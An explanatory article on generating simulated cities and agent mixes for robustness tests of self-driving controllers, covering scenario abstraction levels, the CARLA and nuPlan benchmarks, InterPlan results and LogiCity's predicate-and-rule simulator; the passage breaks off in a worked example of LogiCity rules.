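# Generating Simulated Cities and Agent Mixes from Abstract Rules to Test Robustness

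## What a simulated test city consists of and how many can be made

A simulated test city is a computer model of streets and traffic in which engineers test self-driving software. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) note that manufacturers prove driver assistance systems safe by driving many test kilometres, but that the distance required for more highly automated vehicles would be too expensive. They propose deliberately varying the test situations instead. Some simulators store a fixed list of such situations, while others use general traffic rules and a recipe for filling streets with road users to generate as many different cities as a test needs.

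Suppose an ambulance nears a junction where an elderly pedestrian is crossing, and a self-driving car arrives from the side street. A full description of such an event, according to ASAM's *Key terminology*, part of an industry standard for writing driving tests, answers four questions: where it takes place, who takes part, what they do and when they do it. For the junction that means specifying at least:

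- the street map, with its lanes, crossing, pavements and traffic lights;
- the road users, here an ambulance, a pedestrian and a car;
- where each of them starts, and at what speed;
- where each is heading, since an ambulance without a destination has no reason to enter the junction;
- how each behaves, including who gives way and how fast the pedestrian walks;
- what the self-driving car can see, because a parked van may hide the pedestrian until late.

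A scenario is one concrete situation, made up of a place, its road users, their starting states and their behaviour over a period of time. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international vocabulary for such tests, uses "scene" for a snapshot and "scenario" for a sequence of scenes. In ISO's example, a pedestrian steps into the street while a car approaches at a pre-set speed, and the car should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

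### Agents and agent mixes

An agent is any road user in the simulation that moves and makes decisions, such as a car, bus, pedestrian or cyclist. Parked vehicles and trees usually count as scenery, though ISO allows the same object to be static in one scenario and dynamic in another, as when a tree falls in front of the car. The ego agent is the one whose controller engineers are training or testing. A controller is the program that turns what the agent senses into actions such as braking. ASAM's *Terms and definitions* allows a scenario to have several ego vehicles or none, but one is the simplest case.

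The agent mix, which some papers call "agent composition", is the number of agents of each kind in a city. Ten agents of five possible kinds (cars, buses, ambulances, pedestrians and cyclists) allow 1,001 different mixes, not counting differences in where the agents start.

A held-out mix is an agent mix that appears in testing but never in training. *LogiCity* (2024), which introduced a simulator whose traffic obeys rules written in logic, gives an example. The controller might train in some cities with ambulances and pedestrians and in others with police cars and pedestrians, then be tested with ambulances and police cars together. It has seen each kind of vehicle before but not this combination, so it may well fail if it learned habits for particular combinations rather than the rule behind them.

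### Building, replaying or sampling a scenario

A person can lay out the junction by hand, placing the ambulance forty metres away and choosing when the pedestrian starts walking. A hand-built scenario contains exactly what its maker intended and is good for checking that a known fault has been fixed, but it is slow to make. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) call hand-crafted scenarios "labor-intensive and inevitably incomplete", and *ScenarioControl* (2026) says that scripted behaviour captures too little of the diversity of real driving.

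Engineers can use recorded traffic, meaning vehicle and pedestrian movements that sensors logged on real roads, instead of inventing it. They load a log, remove one car and put the ego agent in its place, so the streets and speeds are real. Wu and colleagues describe most logged miles as steady lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, whereas the aggressive cut-ins and near misses that largely determine whether a vehicle is ready for deployment are rare.

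Replayed traffic also does not react to the ego agent. If the ego agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded van behind it keeps to its old track and hits it, a collision that an attentive van driver would have avoided. A simulation runs in closed loop when the ego agent's actions change what happens next. In pure replay, those actions change only the ego agent's own position. Developers can partly fix this by letting driving programs control the other vehicles, so that the log supplies only the starting positions.

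The remaining option is a generator, a program that produces scenarios by choosing at random within a set of rules. The rules might allow between five and thirty agents, at most two of them ambulances, and require each to start on a suitable lane or pavement with a goal some distance away. The program uses random numbers to decide everything the rules leave open, so new random numbers produce a new city. This is called procedural generation, in which people write only the algorithm and its limits, and the algorithm makes the content.

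A recipe needs constraints because unlimited randomness produces poor cities. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considers a program that places 12 cars uniformly at random among all possible configurations. Some cars face sideways or backwards, which is unrealistic, and some occupy the same space, which is impossible. One common way to apply constraints is rejection sampling, which Wu and colleagues use. The program draws a starting position and, if the agent would begin in a collision or breaking a traffic rule, discards it and draws again.

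*ScenarioControl* says the procedural simulators MetaDrive and SMARTS scale better, but finds them weak on realistic behaviour and rare events. The criticism about rare events seems to apply more to particular generators than to procedural generation itself, because an author can make a generator produce any rare event they think of, at whatever rate they choose. Wu and colleagues, for example, include crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers in theirs. Realistic behaviour is harder to produce because it is harder to specify than an object such as a traffic cone.

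Developers combine these sources. A street map may come from recorded data while a generator supplies the agents, and a large training run may start some simulations from logged positions and others from random ones.

### From a sentence to a single run

Engineers describe scenarios at different levels of detail, usually using the names given by Menzel and colleagues. A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities, each with a range and, if needed, a probability distribution over it. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, and a simulator can run only scenarios at this level. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, found these three to be the most common categories in the earlier reviews they compared.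 Concrete scenarios came first. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) traces them to the need to specify traffic for simulation, and describes logical scenarios as a natural extension from which testers could sample.

*SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical tool for writing driving tests, carries one junction through all three:

| Grade | A right turn across a bicycle's path |
|---|---|
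| Functional | The ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a bicycle crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5 to 3.5 m; ego speed 1.0 to 2.0 m/s; bicycle speed 0.8 to 1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m; ego speed 1.3 m/s; bicycle speed 1.0 m/s |

In steps of 0.1, the middle row covers 11 lane widths, 11 ego speeds and 5 bicycle speeds, which combine into 605 concrete scenarios. Halving the step gives 3,969, and continuous ranges give infinitely many, as Menzel and colleagues observe. But every one of them has one car turning right across the path of one bicycle, and none contains an ambulance. It is therefore easy to generate a large number of scenarios, and the number by itself is weak evidence that a test set is varied.

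A description can also allow variety by leaving open what kind of agent is present. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* adds a level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. It is formal enough for a computer to process but specifies only the intent, for example an emergency vehicle cutting in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. A program can then choose the road and whether the vehicle is a police car, an ambulance or a fire truck. Similarly, *LogiCity*'s rules refer to any ambulance and any nearby agent, so they apply to every agent mix.

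Wide ranges include some impossible combinations of values. In ASAM's sample concrete scenario, a car goes from rest to 60 km/h in 24 seconds while moving from the 50-metre mark to the 250-metre mark. These values are consistent, since steady acceleration would cover exactly 200 metres. The matching logical scenario allows a final speed as low as 40 km/h and travel from the 25-metre mark to the 350-metre mark. If a sampler picks these values together, the car must travel 325 metres in 24 seconds, but steady acceleration from rest to 40 km/h would cover only about 133 metres. Menzel and colleagues address this problem by attaching conditions to the ranges, such as that an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes.

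### Cities for training and cities for testing

Many of the controllers that engineers test in generated cities learn by reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and adjusts itself to increase its total over a whole drive. In *LogiCity*, the ego agent loses reward when it breaks a traffic rule or takes too long. Because no one shows the controller the right action, it needs a lot of practice, which is one reason developers want cities that are easy to generate.

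Self-play also supplies the traffic. Many copies of one learning controller drive among each other, so the surrounding drivers improve as the controller does, and the situations grow harder without anyone designing them. Wu and colleagues warn that the copies can settle into degenerate, perfectly symmetric habits that work only among drivers that share them. They counter this partly by mixing in road users that follow fixed rules.

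Domain randomisation varies the conditions of the simulation during training, such as vehicle size, road friction or how sharply a car responds to the brake. The hope is that the conditions of later use fall within the range the controller has practised on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remark in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that procedural generation can count as a form of domain randomisation, and the two are often used together.

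A robustness test checks whether performance holds when conditions differ from those of training or those the designers had in mind. Wu and colleagues report that PDM-Closed, a hand-engineered planning program, scores 92.13 out of 100 on common types of urban driving but 42 out of 100 on a set of rare situations that includes accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. Some of the drop may occur because the rare scenes are harder, so other controllers' scores on the same scenes matter too.

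Kirk and colleagues define a learned controller's generalisation gap as its average reward under training conditions minus its average reward under test conditions. The gap is informative only alongside the test score, because a controller that acts at random does equally badly in both conditions and has a gap of about zero.

A generator can produce cities for training or for testing, and the two uses call for different recipes. Training cities should be plentiful and varied, while test cities should reveal something that training did not already guarantee. Developers learn rather little by training on one recipe and testing on new cities from the same recipe. The new cities have different street corners and starting positions, but if the recipe never puts more than two ambulances in a city, no test city will have three. Anything the recipe's writer left out is missing from both training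 and testing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this procedure tests for little beyond whether the controller has memorised its training levels. They still prefer it to the older habit of testing on the training environment itself, and would make it the standard minimum.

Restricting the number of training cities makes such a test somewhat harder. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, controllers train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range. Changing the recipe between training and testing makes a stronger test. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the options with friction and gravity. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, like a city with both ambulances and police cars when each training city had only one or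 the other. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, like a city with far denser traffic than any in training. Kirk and colleagues rank a category absent from training, which in a city would be a new kind of agent, as harder still. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with entirely unseen values.

All of this requires that testers can set the agent mix directly. If a generator accepts only a random seed (the number that starts its random choices), testers can't specify three ambulances, and finding out which factor caused a failure takes considerable work. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend generators that randomise the fine detail but let researchers control the main factors. Developers also need a new held-out mix whenever they train on the old one. For example, if they find that their controller fails with three ambulances and add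 such cities to the training recipe, that mix is no longer held out.

### Coverage and realism

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations a set of tests reaches. The 605 versions of the right turn above cover lane widths well but agent mixes hardly at all. Any claim of coverage therefore depends on first choosing which differences matter. Menzel and colleagues found that existing techniques for picking representative values gave a systematic set of tests but no way to determine meaningful coverage.

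Realism is how closely simulated scenes and behaviour match the world in the respects that affect the result. A flat grid of coloured squares may be realistic enough to test whether a car gives way to an ambulance, but useless for testing whether its camera recognises one. To assess the realism of behaviour, researchers compare simulated movements with logged human ones. Wu and colleagues caution that this comparison and a driving score catch different faults, because a controller can move much as people do and still drive badly, or score well by being more cautious than any human driver. Zhou and colleagues report that every review they examined criticised the lack of standard measures for the quality and relevance of scenarios.

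## CARLA and nuPlan: hand-built towns, fixed scenario lists and recorded traffic

CARLA and nuPlan are the most widely adopted driving simulators, as Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* CARLA's towns are hand-built, while nuPlan takes its streets and the starting positions of its traffic from recordings of real driving. Researchers compare controllers on fixed lists of tests in both simulators, and those who build newer systems that generate their cities still report results on these lists.

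### CARLA's towns, routes and scripted events

CARLA, released in 2017, renders its towns in three dimensions and simulates cameras and other sensors, so testers can run a complete driving system in it, from camera images to steering. It also models in some detail how a vehicle responds to the wheel and the pedals. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes controllers that were trained in a simpler simulator and made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The controllers coped only when the researchers varied the steering and acceleration response during training.

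A CARLA test consists of a town, a route through it and a set of events along the way, each of which starts when the ego agent comes near. A script drives the other cars, which follow their lanes and keep their distance. The first public leaderboard, Leaderboard 1.0, has ten types of event, which its designers took from a US government typology of the situations that precede crashes. Examples include a loss of control on a poor surface and a car that runs a red light across the ego agent's path. The leaderboard comes with 76 public routes, 50 for training and 26 for testing. Longest6, a popular alternative, uses the six longest of these routes in each of six towns, for a total of 36. Leaderboard 2.0 has much longer routes and nearly forty types of event. On a long route, an early mistake can spoil the result for everything that follows. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark built on CARLA, avoids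 this by using 220 short routes with one event each, five for each of 44 types of event.

The leaderboards' main metric, the driving score, is the percentage of the route that the ego agent completes multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. On Leaderboard 1.0 a collision with a vehicle multiplies the factor by 0.6 and a red-light violation by 0.7, so a car that finishes its route with one of each scores 42 out of 100. Controllers that drive very differently can get similar scores. One of Sisask and colleagues' two controllers completed 84% of the Leaderboard 1.0 test routes on average and the other 56%, but the first committed more offences, and they scored 29 and 30 respectively.

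Results vary with the random seed even on fixed routes, so Sisask and colleagues ran every route three times. The scripted traffic also has faults. Across three benchmarks, their better controller had 15 collisions with other vehicles. In three of these collisions a scripted car hit it from behind, in one a scripted car drove into oncoming traffic, and in one the vehicles were already in contact when the route began. Up to a third of the collisions may therefore be due more to the test than to the controller.

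A CARLA user can change the weather or add cars with a few lines of code, but new streets and new kinds of event take manual work. Wu and colleagues put CARLA's rendering speed at tens of frames per second, too slow for the billions of steps that learning from scratch requires. The existing routes may also be becoming too easy for some controllers. Gigaflow, which learned by self-play on variants of CARLA's maps, scores 93 on the Leaderboard 1.0 test routes and 92 on Longest6, though it receives the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images.

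### How nuPlan turns recordings into tests

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan as 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software labelled the position of every road user and inferred the state of the traffic lights from whether cars were moving or waiting. The team left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have degraded the labels. Another program sorted the recordings into 73 scenario types.

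Traffic in nuPlan's cities has local patterns that a modeller might not think of, such as double parking in Boston and crowded pick-up points outside Las Vegas casinos. These patterns affect learned controllers. One trained only on Las Vegas scored 0.57 out of 1 there, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

A nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It starts from a recorded moment, after which the controller under test (researchers in this field call it a planner) drives the ego vehicle. In the non-reactive version everyone else repeats the recording. In the reactive version the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a car's acceleration:

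dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it should keep. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and δ sets how soon acceleration tapers off as the car nears v₀. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until v equals v₀. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and the car slows.

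The formula controls only speed. IDM cars stay on the centre line of their lane and respond to whatever is in front of them, so they never overtake, and they ignore a car in the next lane even where the two lanes are about to merge. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

The score for one scenario also has two parts, a weighted average and a set of multipliers applied to it. The multipliers come from four checks. The ego vehicle must not cause a collision, leave the drivable area or drive against the traffic, and it must make at least some progress. Failing a check sets the whole score to 0, or halves it for certain lesser collisions and wrong-way offences. The weighted average covers keeping enough time before a possible collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping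 to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that scores 40% on progress and is perfect on everything else gets (5 + 2 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 81 out of 100, so timid driving loses few points.

### PDM-Closed on val14 and InterPlan

Most papers report nuPlan results on val14, which contains 1,118 scenarios from 14 common types. PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, scored 92.13 on it. At each step, PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate plans along its lane by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions (on the centre line, or a metre to either side). It cannot change lanes. It simulates each plan assuming all other road users keep a constant velocity, rates the outcomes with a formula close to the nuPlan score, and follows the best one.

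Hallgarten and colleagues built InterPlan to test whether such scores carry over to rare situations. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, edging past a parked vehicle, overtaking through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. The team kept nuPlan's recorded streets and added traffic cones, crashed cars or stopped buses. For the lane changes, they moved the destination to another lane and placed cars at random around the ego vehicle, with gaps of up to 33 metres in dense traffic and 100 metres in light traffic. Some of these cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others only once it has fully merged.

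They also changed the score so that its weighted average includes the share of required lane changes the ego vehicle completes, and a vehicle that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. They dropped the penalty for driving against traffic in the overtaking and accident scenarios, because the vehicle can't get past any other way.

PDM-Closed scored 42, the best result among the eight existing controllers that Hallgarten and colleagues tested, but that figure overstates its ability. It scored 74 on edging past parked vehicles, 48 on jaywalkers, 18 on construction zones, 9 on overtaking and 0 on accident sites. It also scored 62 on each of the three lane-change types, although it never reached the target lane. More than half of its total therefore comes from lane-change tests in which it drove smoothly and safely but in the wrong lane.

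Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, extended PDM-Closed with candidate plans that lead into the other lanes on the route. With 15 candidates, their version, SPDM, scored 92.28 on val14 and 42.00 on InterPlan, practically the same as PDM-Closed. With 60, it scored 91.60 and 63.66. The number of candidates alone does not explain the gain on InterPlan, because PDM-Closed with 60 lane-following candidates scored only 42.96 there. Wu and colleagues see a trade-off in the SPDM results, with no single setting strong on both benchmarks. That seems too harsh, since going from 15 to 60 candidates loses 0.68 points on val14 and gains more than 21 on InterPlan.

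*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) went further in the same direction. Its rule-based controller, RAD, recomputes its possible paths at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones) and relaxes some rules when something blocks the road. It scores 72 on InterPlan, slightly above the 70.87 of Wu and colleagues' learned controller. The table adds two learned controllers whose scores appear in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026).

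| Controller | How it drives | val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Picks among 15 plans in its own lane | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 plans | Practically the same | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 plans | Adds plans that lead into other lanes | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| RAD | Changes lanes and replans its path constantly | 92.31 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitates recorded drivers | 82.80 | 25.76 |
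| Self-play controller | Learned by self-play on nuPlan's maps | 67.24 | 42.10 |

The first four rows are within one point of each other on val14 but differ by up to 30 points on InterPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenarios researchers call hard are hard only for a controller that cannot change lanes, and the scores support this. This weakens the case that rule-based driving is inherently brittle and strengthens the case against val14, where a controller can score 92 whether or not it can change lanes. The last row also supports this, since the self-play controller trails PDM-Closed by 25 points on val14 but matches it on InterPlan.

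### The same scenes with different drivers

Both benchmarks rely on IDM cars, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this may favour controllers built on IDM, such as PDM-Closed. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *nuPlan-R* by using a neural network trained on driving data to control the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle. On Test14-Hard, a selection of difficult nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of PlanTF, which imitates human drivers, rose from 60.34 to 73.41. On randomly chosen scenarios PDM-Closed lost only about one point, so the type of traffic matters most when the ego vehicle has to negotiate with other cars.

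Peng and colleagues also replayed the human driver's recorded drive through the Test14-Hard scenarios. It scored 68.80 among IDM cars and 85.85 among the learned ones, which suggests that IDM traffic differs greatly from the traffic the human was responding to. But the learned cars may be biased too. They learned from human driving, as PlanTF did, and could suit PlanTF for much the same reason that IDM traffic suits PDM-Closed.

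The 2026 study by Distelzweig and colleagues varied the drivers more widely. It ran each controller against several kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. PDM-Closed scored 24.11 among IDM cars, 20.76 among aggressive drivers and 8.42 among cautious ones. It did worst among cautious drivers because hesitant cars block the road and it cannot go around them. The study's self-play controller almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars. Longer training did not steadily close the gap.

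### Scoring realism with WOSAC

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) is a standard test of how realistic simulated traffic is. Entrants use their own programs to control all the road users in a scene and upload the simulated movements, which the organisers compare with what really happened. According to Wu and colleagues, each scene is a 9.1-second recording. The program receives the first 1.1 seconds and simulates the remaining 8 seconds for up to 128 agents, 32 times with different random choices.

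The scoring software uses the 32 versions to estimate how likely the program is to produce each value of a feature, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or distance to the road edge. It then checks how likely the recorded value was under that estimate, so a program scores well if it often produces what really happened. In the 2024 edition, the total score is weighted 0.20 for how agents move, 0.45 for how they interact and 0.35 for how they relate to the map.

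On Distelzweig and colleagues' interactive scenes, agents that moved at random scored 0.41, IDM cars 0.67 and SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic, 0.74. The recordings scored 0.80, so the useful range is only 0.41 to 0.80. Movement also has a small weight in the total. IDM cars scored 0.25 for movement against 0.50 for recorded drivers, but this lowered their total by only 0.05.

WOSAC does not reward plausible behaviour that differs from the recording. If a driver could equally well have waited or gone, a program that always picks the option the driver did not take loses points. WOSAC also cannot reward behaviour that the recordings hardly contain. Wu and colleagues note that Waymo's data has very few cyclists, and for an invented agent mix there is no recording to compare with at all. A realism score also does not measure how demanding the traffic is as a test. The aggressive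 and cautious drivers that Distelzweig and colleagues used both scored 0.68, yet PDM-Closed did more than twice as well among the aggressive ones.

### What hand-built tests are good for

The results of searching recordings for difficult scenarios are part of the case for building tests by hand. Hallgarten and colleagues looked through val14 for scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and found 51. In 20, the simulation was at fault because the ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object appeared out of nowhere. In another 8, IDM cars drove dangerously, for instance through a red light. A further 13 were basic failures such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining 10 were collisions, either with pedestrians who repeated their recorded steps regardless of the car or, at merges, with IDM cars that ignored the neighbouring lane. None of the 51 contained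 an interactive lane change.

Failures are easier to interpret in scenarios that a person has designed. InterPlan's jaywalkers appear in places such as bus stops, where a careful driver would expect them, and start walking when the ego vehicle approaches, so that it always has a chance to react. Its crash sites copy common accidents such as rear-end collisions. Designers can also include events that would be dangerous and unethical to stage. Hallgarten and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop for a child who runs into the street. CARLA's designers likewise based their first event list on situations that lead to crashes rather than on those that fill most driving hours.

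A fixed list also lets researchers compare results across years. The best InterPlan score in Hallgarten and colleagues' paper was 53, from a controller that combined PDM-Closed with a language model. In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues raised the best score to 74 by combining RAD with another language model. Because researchers knew what the scenarios contained, they could also work out which missing ability explained the early failures.

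The drawback is that there are only ten scenarios per type, so a single success can decide a result. PDM-Closed scored 9 on overtaking because of the one scenario without oncoming traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge that designing scenarios by hand limited how many they could include.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes how users can make new scenarios through InterPlan's configuration interface by naming a recorded scene and adding codes for traffic density, destination, the behaviour of other drivers and special events. The streets are still those of the recordings, however, and nuPlan labels moving road users only as vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles. A tester can ask for denser or more assertive traffic, but not for two ambulances and a bus, because the labels don't distinguish between types of vehicle.

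## How LogiCity builds cities from predicates, rules and an agent list

In LogiCity, a tester who wants two ambulances and a bus adds three entries to a list. The simulator places the vehicles on its streets and derives their behaviour from general traffic rules, so nobody has to script what an ambulance does near a bus. *LogiCity*, which Bowen Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, describes the simulator as a test bed for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. It was not designed to approve self-driving software, which helps explain why the city is a flat grid with elaborate rules.

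### The three inputs

A user gives LogiCity a set of predicates, a set of rules and a list of agents. A predicate is a yes-or-no property or relation, and the published version has 17. Nine describe what an agent is: IsPedestrian, IsCar, IsAmbulance, IsBus, IsPolice, IsTiro (a novice driver), IsReckless, IsOld and IsYoung. IsAtInter and IsInInter indicate whether an agent is at the edge of a junction or inside one. The other six relate two agents to each other: IsClose, NextTo, LeftOf, RightOf, HigherPri (X has priority over Y) and CollidingClose (X is about to collide with Y).

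A rule is a statement over these predicates that determines how any agent must act. An agent has four possible actions: Stop, Slow, Normal and Fast. LogiCity has four difficulty modes. The hardest, expert, has 13 rules, of which seven lead to Stop, three to Slow and three to Fast. An agent defaults to Normal when no rule applies.

The agent list has one entry per agent, with its attributes and a priority number for right of way. An ambulance's entry marks both IsCar and IsAmbulance as true, and in the sample city descriptions buses and police cars also count as cars, so a rule about cars covers all of them unless it makes an exception. The vocabulary has no cyclists. The map has no traffic lights, so who goes first at a junction depends on the agents' priority numbers, their kinds and which agents are already in the junction.

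### How to read a rule

Li and colleagues illustrate their notation, which they take from the logic programming language Prolog, with this rule:

```
Stop(X) :- IsClose(X, Y), IsAmbulance(Y)
```

The part before ":-" is the head, or conclusion, and the part after it is the body, or conditions. The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". X and Y are variables, placeholders that any agent can fill. In words, any agent that is close to an ambulance stops. The full logical form makes the hidden "all" and "some" explicit:

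∀X [ ∃Y ( IsClose(X, Y) ∧ IsAmbulance(Y) ) → Stop(X) ]

This means that for all X, if there exists a Y such that X is close to Y and Y is an ambulance, then X stops. Variables in the head always get "for all", and variables that occur only in the body get "there exists". The order matters because each X can have its own Y, so two cars at opposite ends of town can stop for different ambulances. If "there exists" came first, the rule would hold as long as cars near one particular ambulance stopped, even if cars near another drove on.

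The notation allows X and Y to be the same agent, so IsClose must be false for an agent paired with itself. Otherwise, every ambulance would never move.

When several rules have the same head, any one of them can make it true. In a simple example on LogiCity's project page, *Advancing NeSy AI with Abstract Urban Simulation*, three Stop rules make an agent stop if it is about to collide with another agent, if it is at a junction that another agent occupies, or if it is at a junction with an agent of higher priority. Otherwise, it does not stop.

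The expert rules use this to rank the actions. For example:

```
Slow(X) :- Not(Stop(X)), IsTiro(X), IsPedestrian(Y), IsClose(X, Y)
```

In expert mode, every Slow rule requires that no Stop rule applies to the agent, and every Fast rule requires that neither Stop nor Slow applies, so no agent can receive two orders at once. For example, a novice driver near a pedestrian slows down only if no Stop rule applies to it.

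Read literally, some rule bodies cover more situations than a driver would expect. One expert rule makes X stop if it is at a junction and Y is in a junction, with exceptions for ambulances and elderly agents. The body does not require the two junctions to be the same, so a car could stop at an empty junction because a bus is crossing another, if the car's field of view contains both. Another expert rule slows a police car when two young agents are next to each other anywhere in its view. The conference slides for *LogiCity* include a narrower version in which one of the two must also be next to the police car.

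### Streets, starting points and routes

The map is a grid with one layer for each of eight features: traffic streets, walking streets, crossings, houses, offices, garages, stores and gas stations. A layer holds a 1 in every cell that has its feature and a 0 everywhere else. Each agent adds a layer for its position and planned route, so a city with 12 agents has 20 layers.

At the start the program draws a random starting point and goal for each agent, without letting any two collide. Pedestrians travel between houses, offices and stores, and cars between garages, gas stations and stores. The two groups plan their routes differently:

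- For pedestrians, LogiCity uses A\*, a search method that gives preference to partial routes that seem likely to be short overall. It searches only walking streets and crossings, so no pedestrian ever jaywalks.
- For cars, LogiCity first turns the traffic streets into a network of one-way links, because cars must keep to the right. It then attaches the start and the goal to this network and finds the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for that purpose.

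An agent that reaches its goal starts again from there with a new random goal, so the streets never empty.

An agent's route determines where it goes, and the rules determine only how fast, as with nuPlan's IDM cars. A car in LogiCity therefore cannot swerve around a stopped bus. LogiCity's pedestrians also follow the rules, unlike nuPlan's.

### One time step

Once the routes are in place, the simulation repeats the same cycle, as *LogiCity* sets out in its pseudocode:

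1. For each agent, the program cuts out the part of the map within that agent's field of view and lists the agents in it, including the agent itself.
2. It computes which predicates are true of these agents. This is called grounding: the program fills the variables with the agents present and records a 1 or a 0 for every case.
3. It passes the result and the rules to Z3, a solver that works out which truth values fit a set of logical statements. Z3 returns a value for each of Stop, Slow, Normal and Fast.
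4. When every agent has its action, the program moves them all and updates the map.

An ambulance outside an agent's field of view does not affect that agent. All agents choose their actions from the same map, so none can react to a move that another makes in the same step. A car that sees the ambulance set off will respond one step later.

In the driving test, a learned controller replaces the solver for the ego agent. It receives the grounding but never the rules, so it must learn from experience when to stop. The simulator has the rules and can check every choice against them exactly, which is much harder with a recording of real traffic.

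The simulation runs in closed loop. If the ego agent hurries and enters a junction first, the others yield to it, but if it arrives late, it has to wait. In one published comparison, two controllers drove in the same test city, and by step 125 their different decisions had led to very different traffic around them.

### Why the easy-mode vector has 85 entries

A neural network usually needs a fixed-length input, but the number of agents in view changes, so LogiCity reserves room for five agents, including the ego agent. When fewer are in view, it fills the empty places with zeros, and when there are more, it leaves out the extra ones. At a crowded junction, the input may therefore omit an ambulance that the controller should stop for.

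Easy mode uses seven predicates about a single agent (IsPedestrian, IsCar, IsAmbulance, IsTiro, IsOld, IsAtInter and IsInInter) and two about a pair (HigherPri and CollidingClose). Each single-agent predicate needs one entry per agent, so five agents require 7 × 5 = 35 entries. Each pair predicate needs one entry per ordered pair, since HigherPri(bus, car) and HigherPri(car, bus) are different facts. Five agents form 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs, counting each agent paired with itself, so the two pair predicates need 2 × 25 = 50 entries, bringing the total to 85.

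In general, a predicate that takes r agents needs Nʳ entries when N agents are in view, and the vector's length is the sum over all predicates:

| Mode | Predicates about one agent | Predicates about a pair | Entries | Actions that the rules govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 2 | 7 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 85 | Stop |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | 8 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 140 | Stop |
| Hard | 11 | 6 | 11 × 5 + 6 × 25 = 205 | Stop |
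| Expert | 11 | 6 | 205 | All four |

Entries for pairs make up most of the vector as N grows. With room for ten agents, the hard-mode vector would have 710 entries, 600 of them for pairs, which may be one reason the limit is five agents.

The mode also determines which differences between cities the controller can detect. IsBus appears only in medium mode and above, and IsPolice only in hard mode and above. In easy mode a bus and a police car both count only as cars, so replacing one with the other, with the same position, route and priority, leaves all 85 entries unchanged. The example below therefore uses expert rules.

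### The same rules with a bus and with a police car

Take a city with an ambulance, a bus and an elderly pedestrian. The bus is driving along a street between two junctions, and the pedestrian is on the pavement right beside it, on its right. The ambulance is some way behind, and the pedestrian is on its right too. Nobody is about to collide. These are the facts that matter:

- IsAmbulance(ambulance) and IsBus(bus)
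- IsPedestrian(pedestrian) and IsOld(pedestrian)
- RightOf(pedestrian, ambulance) and RightOf(pedestrian, bus)
- NextTo(pedestrian, bus)

The three agents fill 11 × 3 + 6 × 9 = 87 of the 205 entries in the vector, and the other 118 are padding.

Three of the published rules are enough to show what happens. In each of them, X stops if some Y meets the conditions:

| Rule | Who X is | Where X is | Who Y is | Where Y is |
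|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly rule | An ambulance | Anywhere | An elderly agent | To the right of X |
| Bus rule | A bus | Neither at a junction nor in one | A pedestrian | To the right of X and next to it |
| Police rule | Any car except an ambulance or a police car | Neither at a junction nor in one | A police car | To the left of X and close to it |

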